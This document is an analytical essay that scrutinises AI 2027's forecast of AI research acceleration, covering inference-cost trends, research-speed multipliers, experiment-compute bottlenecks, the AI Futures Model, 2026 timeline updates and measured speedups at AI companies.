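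In the original forecast, Lifland and Jurkovic count a task only if the AI completes it at least as quickly and cheaply as a human would. This rule made no difference to METR's results at the time, because the AIs were perhaps 5 to 10 times cheaper than humans on average and about 5 times faster. In their simpler method, which extends METR's trend, they therefore reduced the cost-and-speed gap to four months. That reduction would no longer be justified if newer models used so much inference that they cost nearly as much as human workers.

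### Prices since the forecast

Most later estimates show slower declines than Lifland assumed. *The Price of Progress* estimates that the price of a given benchmark score falls 5-fold to 10-fold a year. Epoch AI gave roughly the same range in February 2026, and cautioned that its earlier price data, which Lifland had used, were not ideal evidence because they excluded reasoning models and were unusually vulnerable to developers tuning models to the benchmarks. In September 2026, Epoch AI put the decline at 13-fold over a year.

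Coding may be an exception. On WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning programming tasks, the cost of reaching a given score has halved about every two months, a 64-fold drop per year.

The price per token falls much more slowly than the price of a given level of capability, because the same price per token buys a better model over time. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that token prices halve every 1.10 years for the cheapest tier of models and every 1.55 years for the middle tier.

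The table applies the authors' corrected method to different rates of decline. Like their calculation from Epoch AI's prices, it assumes that speed doubles with every 30-fold fall in price.

| Yearly fall in price | Basis | Time for a 30-fold fall | Corrected cost-and-speed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200-fold | Epoch AI, median since January 2024 | 8 months | 19 months |
| 93-fold | Rate used in the December 2025 correction | 9 months | 22 months |
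| 50-fold | Epoch AI, median of all trends | 10 months | 26 months |
| 13-fold | Epoch AI, September 2026 | 16 months | 40 months |
| 5-fold | *The Price of Progress*, low end | 25 months | 63 months |

These figures are too pessimistic if agents also learn to use fewer tokens. According to Epoch AI, o4-mini used 43 million tokens in April 2025 to solve about 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 used 5 million to solve the same share. The cost fell only about threefold because GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, but if both models generate tokens at the same speed, the newer one finishes almost nine times faster. At that rate of improvement, the corrected gap would be about 25 months.

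The decline could also slow. Epoch AI notes that heavily distilled models seem more brittle, that benchmarks may overstate their abilities, and that models below a certain size may never make good general agents. Dean's forecast of a 2-trillion-parameter superintelligence assumes no such limit applies at that size.

Even a 25-month gap is more than three times Lifland's original estimate. If AI had already tripled the overall pace of progress, crossing it would take about eight months, compared with a little over two months for the gap he first estimated.

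## How much do the extra AI researchers speed up research?

Cheaper and faster AI gives a company more research labour, but progress does not grow in proportion to labour because researchers also need chips to run experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore estimate labour and progress separately. They expect the superhuman coder to make coding about 100 times faster but software progress only 5 times faster.

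### The superhuman coder

The figure of 100 allows for the superhuman coder's numbers and skill as well as its 30-fold speed. Writing code then takes almost no time, but the company still has to wait for experiments, interpret the results and decide what to try next. The multiplier of 5 comes from ways in which cheap coding labour could get more out of the same chips:

- **Concentrated compute (1.5 to 3 times).** Companies split their chips among several teams, because one team would leave them idle while it wrote code. Giving the best team all the chips instead of a fifth might make it only 1.5 times as fast. If coding took no time, it could go 5 times as fast.
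- **Smaller experiments (1.2 to 2 times).** Teams look for cheaper versions of their experiments and shift towards research that needs little compute.
- **Less waste (1.2 to 2 times).** AIs check each experiment for bugs, watch it as it runs and stop it once the result is clear.
- **More informative experiments (1.1 to 1.5 times).** One run can test more variables or rule out more alternative explanations.
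- **Lack of diversity (0.8 to 1 times).** The AIs are copies of one another, so they share blind spots.

Together these give 5.8, with a 90% interval from 3.4 to 10, which the authors lower to 5. They call it a guess.

### The superhuman AI researcher

A superhuman AI researcher also chooses the experiments and interprets them. AI 2027 estimates this researcher's multiplier in three ways. The first extends the list above by adding gains from better judgement about what to try, and gives 417, which AI 2027 rejects as too high. The other two give 26 and 24, so AI 2027 settles on 25.

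The estimate of 26 starts with a company whose human researchers all work 30 times as fast. For each hour of their working time, they have a thirtieth of the compute they had before. The authors assume that a tenth of the compute would leave researchers with 40% of their speed, and extend this to a thirtieth:

**remaining speed = 0.4^(log 30 ÷ log 10)**

They give the result as 0.22. (The formula actually gives 0.26, a small difference next to the other uncertainties.) The rest of the calculation goes as follows:

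1. Thirty times the speed, with 22% of it remaining, gives 30 × 0.22, or about 7 times the progress.
2. Thirty times as many researchers add a factor of 3. They can put more thought into designing and analysing each experiment, and pursue theory that needs few chips.
3. Raising everyone to the level of the best researcher adds a factor of 2.5.
4. Replacing varied people with copies of one AI multiplies the total by somewhere between 0.25 and 0.95, or about a half.

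The result is 26, with a 90% interval from 8 to 139. Lifland would have started from 10 instead of 7, because AIs don't sleep, but Kokotajlo preferred 7.

The evidence for the 40% assumption is thin. In a Twitter poll with 185 respondents, the median researcher expected ten times as much compute to make their work between 1.2 and 2 times as fast. Only a Slack poll of six AI safety researchers asked about having a tenth as much compute. Their median answer was 60% of current speed, with a range of 20% to 100%. AI 2027 lowers the figure to 40% because research at leading companies uses more compute. The final multiplier would be about 52 with the 60% figure and about 10 with 20%.

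The factor of 2.5 is based on answers from eight of the authors' friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Their median answer was that a company staffed entirely by researchers as good as its best would progress 6.25 times as fast as one staffed entirely by median researchers. The authors assume that a real company is halfway between the two, so they take the square root of 6.25.

The third method uses interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewer asked how much faster AI would progress if a company had 30 copies of each employee, all working 30 times as fast. The answers ranged from 1.5 to 20 times and averaged about 5. AI 2027 doubles this average to convert overall progress into software progress, then multiplies by 2.5 to account for higher skill. The estimates of 26 and 24 both include this factor of 2.5, so their agreement is weaker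 evidence than it looks.

The five employees also estimated the speedup from each source separately, such as better debugging and smaller experiments. The product of those estimates was about 14, nearly three times their direct estimates of the total speedup. Multiplying separate gains may therefore overstate the total, and the superhuman coder's multiplier was calculated entirely that way. If it were overstated by the same factor, the corrected multiplier would be about 2.

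AI 2027 extrapolates beyond human ability to get its two highest multipliers. The survey of eight attributed a factor of 3.25 to research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. A superintelligent AI researcher is two such jumps above the best human, so AI 2027 multiplies 25 by 3.25 squared, or about 10, to get 250. For artificial superintelligence, it multiplies by another 8 to get 2,000.

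### From multipliers to months

To turn these multipliers into dates, AI 2027 estimates how long each step would take without AI help. It assumes that each doubling of cumulative research improves AI researchers by a fixed factor. In its central case, humans would accumulate 10 years of research before AI matched the company's median researcher and 15 before it matched the best, an increase of 1.5 times. The gap between the best researcher and the next milestone is twice as large, so closing it takes two more increases of that size. These bring the total to about 34 years, 19 more than it takes to match the best researcher.

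| Step | Human researchers alone | With AI help (median) | 80% interval | FutureSearch median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no gap | 0.3 years | 0 to 0.95 years | 0.55 years |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 0.3 years | 0.04 to 56 years | 1 year |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to artificial superintelligence | 95 years | 0.16 years | 0.01 to over 100 years | No estimate |

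The last step would take humans five times as long as the step before it, but in the simulation it takes about half as long. The short takeoff therefore depends on the highest speedup multipliers, which have the least evidence.

The simulation also leaves out uncertainty about the multipliers, as the authors acknowledge. If every multiplier were half as large, each step would take twice as long.

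### Does experiment compute limit progress?

If experiments are the bottleneck, a company with hundreds of thousands of AI researchers may progress little faster than one with far fewer. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI made an argument like this, which Kokotajlo and Lifland summarise and answer. It concerns *r*, the number of times the value of AI research labour doubles when the total research effort doubles. If *r* is above 1, each doubling arrives sooner than the last, even with a fixed supply of chips, and if it is below 1, progress slows.

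Erdil and Barnett put *r* near or below 1 once they account for the need for experiment compute and data. Even if it started higher, they expected it to fall below 1 before software became ten times as efficient. Tom Davidson, whose 2023 report on takeoff speeds influenced the AI 2027 forecast, first estimated 2 and later 1.2. Kokotajlo and Lifland's central case implies about 4. If *r* stayed at 4, ten doublings of software efficiency would take about 2.5 times as long as the first doubling. They would take about 6 times as long if *r* stayed at 1.2, and 10 times as long if it stayed at 1.

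Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Davidson mainly looks at how much less compute new algorithms need to match old results, then doubles the estimate to allow for new abilities. Kokotajlo and Lifland think new abilities deserve more weight, because old algorithms might never reach them at any scale. They compare this to chess, where no amount of study would let a human champion match the best engines.

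AI 2027 accepts that compute limits experiments but argues that better research taste can offset this. An AI that picks experiments three times as valuable makes three times the progress with the same chips. AI 2027 argues that taste could improve at least 1,000-fold beyond the best humans, because returns to better taste do not appear to drop sharply among top researchers and companies pay those researchers very highly.

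This is a good answer to the claim that progress can never outpace the supply of chips. But it does not establish how far taste can improve, because all the evidence comes from differences between humans. A reader of AI 2027's follow-up model also argued that researchers acquire taste by seeing how experiments turn out, and that it goes out of date as the field moves on. A shortage of experiments would therefore slow the growth of taste too.

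AI 2027's figures also allow a rough estimate of how adding inference compute would affect research speed. If 30 times as many researchers triple the pace of progress, doubling their number adds about 25%. Under Dean's budget for late 2027, doubling them would take 6 of the 35 percentage points of compute assigned to experiments. By the 40% assumption, this cut would slow progress by about 7%, leaving it about 16% faster overall. Either Dean's budget gives AI researchers too little compute, or additional copies contribute less once the company already has so many.

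### How the AI Futures Model treats the same problem

The authors replaced the fixed multipliers with a calculation in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published that December. Inference compute now affects the speed of research directly:

1. The company divides its compute in fixed proportions among training, experiments and AI coders.
2. As AI improves, it can do a growing share of coding tasks. The model distributes human and AI labour among the tasks as efficiently as it can. A surplus of labour on one task makes up for little of a shortage on another.
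3. The model takes roughly the square root of total coding labour, because people or AIs working in parallel get in each other's way. A hundred times as much labour counts as a tenfold increase in speed.
4. It combines this labour with experiment compute to get the rate of experiments. The two are complements, so more of one helps less and less if the other stays the same. Extra compute has diminishing returns too, with ten times as much counting as about 4.5 times.
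5. It multiplies the rate of experiments by research taste to get total research effort, then allows for ideas becoming harder to find.

If experiment compute is fixed, even unlimited coding labour can speed up progress only up to a limit. That limit is very uncertain, and the forecast's 90% interval for it runs from 2 to 201 times the normal rate. The fixed proportions are a simplification, and one of the developers suspects they are not the best split. Kokotajlo also wants to reconsider how the model treats speed, because it assumes experiment compute will be the bottleneck.

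The new model gives a slower takeoff than the AI 2027 model, in which each doubling of the progress multiplier took about 0.7 times as long as the last. In the new model's median case, each doubling takes 1.2 times as long as the last if research taste is the only thing improving. The doublings get faster in 38% of simulations, and in 17% they speed up at least as sharply as in AI 2027. According to AI Futures Project, most of the change comes from a lower estimate of how quickly AI gains research taste, based on how fast AIs have passed through the human range on other skills.

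The table gives the time from the Automated Coder to artificial superintelligence. An AI counts as an Automated Coder if a company would rather give up its human programmers than stop using AI to code, so this milestone is easier to reach than a superhuman coder.

| | Model with Lifland's parameters | Lifland's overall view |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of less than 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| Chance of less than 3 years | 43% | 60% |
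| Median | About 5 years | About 2 years |

Kokotajlo's overall median was about 1.5 years. He and Lifland both expect a faster takeoff than the model predicts, partly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. Lifland adds that a company with abundant labour could move into research that needs fewer experiments. These adjustments are judgements and more than halve Lifland's median.

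The new model also pushes the forecast arrival of the superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031 when both models use Lifland's median parameters. About one year of that five-year delay comes from including experiment compute. Another two come from expecting less help from AI before the milestone, partly because the old model left out the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, built a smaller model with 8 parameters instead of 33. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, labour's share of the combined returns to labour and compute lies between 12% and 35%. The share makes little difference to the forecast date because both inputs grow quickly. But the model omits superhuman research taste, which leaves open how fast the later stages of a takeoff would be.

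### The 2026 forecast updates

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Coding agents had improved faster than either expected. Kokotajlo estimated that the length of tasks they can complete, as measured by METR, was doubling about every four months instead of every five and a half.

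The next update, in August, moved the dates slightly earlier again. AI Futures Project now relied most on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo estimated the uplift at 2 and expected the gain, meaning the uplift minus 1, to double every five months. An Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of about 20, or a gain of 19. Growing from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which gives spring 2028. The full model also allows the doublings to speed up.

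The August update made the takeoff somewhat slower because it included a delay that the earlier version had ignored. A company has to train a new model before it can benefit from better algorithms. But Lifland also raised the expected rate of improvement in research taste, after preliminary results from P-Zero Research suggested that Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in taste on tasks with checkable answers. According to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project update, Kokotajlo's median for an AI at least as good as top experts in virtually every field was November 2028.

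### Measured speedups

Most direct measurements cover engineering work, so they show added labour, not the resulting progress. Researchers' impressions are also unreliable. In METR's early-2025 experiment, open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. A later METR study found a speedup of 1.04 to 1.2 times but probably missed the largest gains. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour, and 30% to 50% said they withheld tasks from the study for that reason (METR, 2026).

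Evidence from inside AI companies points to larger gains. Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors to OpenAI's Codex software. On 8% of their working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier, they produced code that would have taken an engineer more than 24 hours without AI. The estimates came from language models, and Epoch AI treats them as an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something different.

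Anthropic staff merged eight times as much code per day in that quarter as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) used this to estimate how much more productive researchers became. If they used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, they become √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, because AI probably helps less with the most important code. If AI also writes 1.8 times as many lines to do the same job, the figure falls to about 2. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the assumptions.

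Kwa then converted labour into progress using a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress grows with labour to the power of 0.55 and compute to the power of 0.45. With compute unchanged, researchers who are 2.8 times as productive make progress 1.8 times as fast. AI 2027's first step rests on the assumption that a tenth of the compute leaves 40% of the speed, which implies a similar labour exponent, 0.6. Greenblatt's formula would turn 30 times the speed into 6.5 times the progress, close to AI 2027's figure of 7.

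A more direct measurement came in November 2026, after a METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. This estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times as fast depending on the analysis of the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when the team included other companies' models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative.

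These figures describe overall progress. If software normally accounts for half of overall progress, as AI 2027 assumes, and AI supplies 80% of the gain, then doubling the overall pace corresponds to a software multiplier of about 2.6. The lower estimate, an overall pace of 1.4 times normal, corresponds to a software multiplier of about 1.6. Both are well below the superhuman coder's multiplier of 5.

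*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) judged that the METR result put reality several months ahead of AI 2027. In August, the AI 2027 team had estimated that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires a doubling of progress plausibly caused by AI. Anthropic had said only, in its share-offering filing, that it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

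METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This counts against the view that a shortage of experiment compute already cancels most of the benefit of extra labour. It is much weaker evidence about a workforce that thinks 30 times as fast as humans, because that workforce would have far less compute per hour of work than Anthropic's researchers have now.
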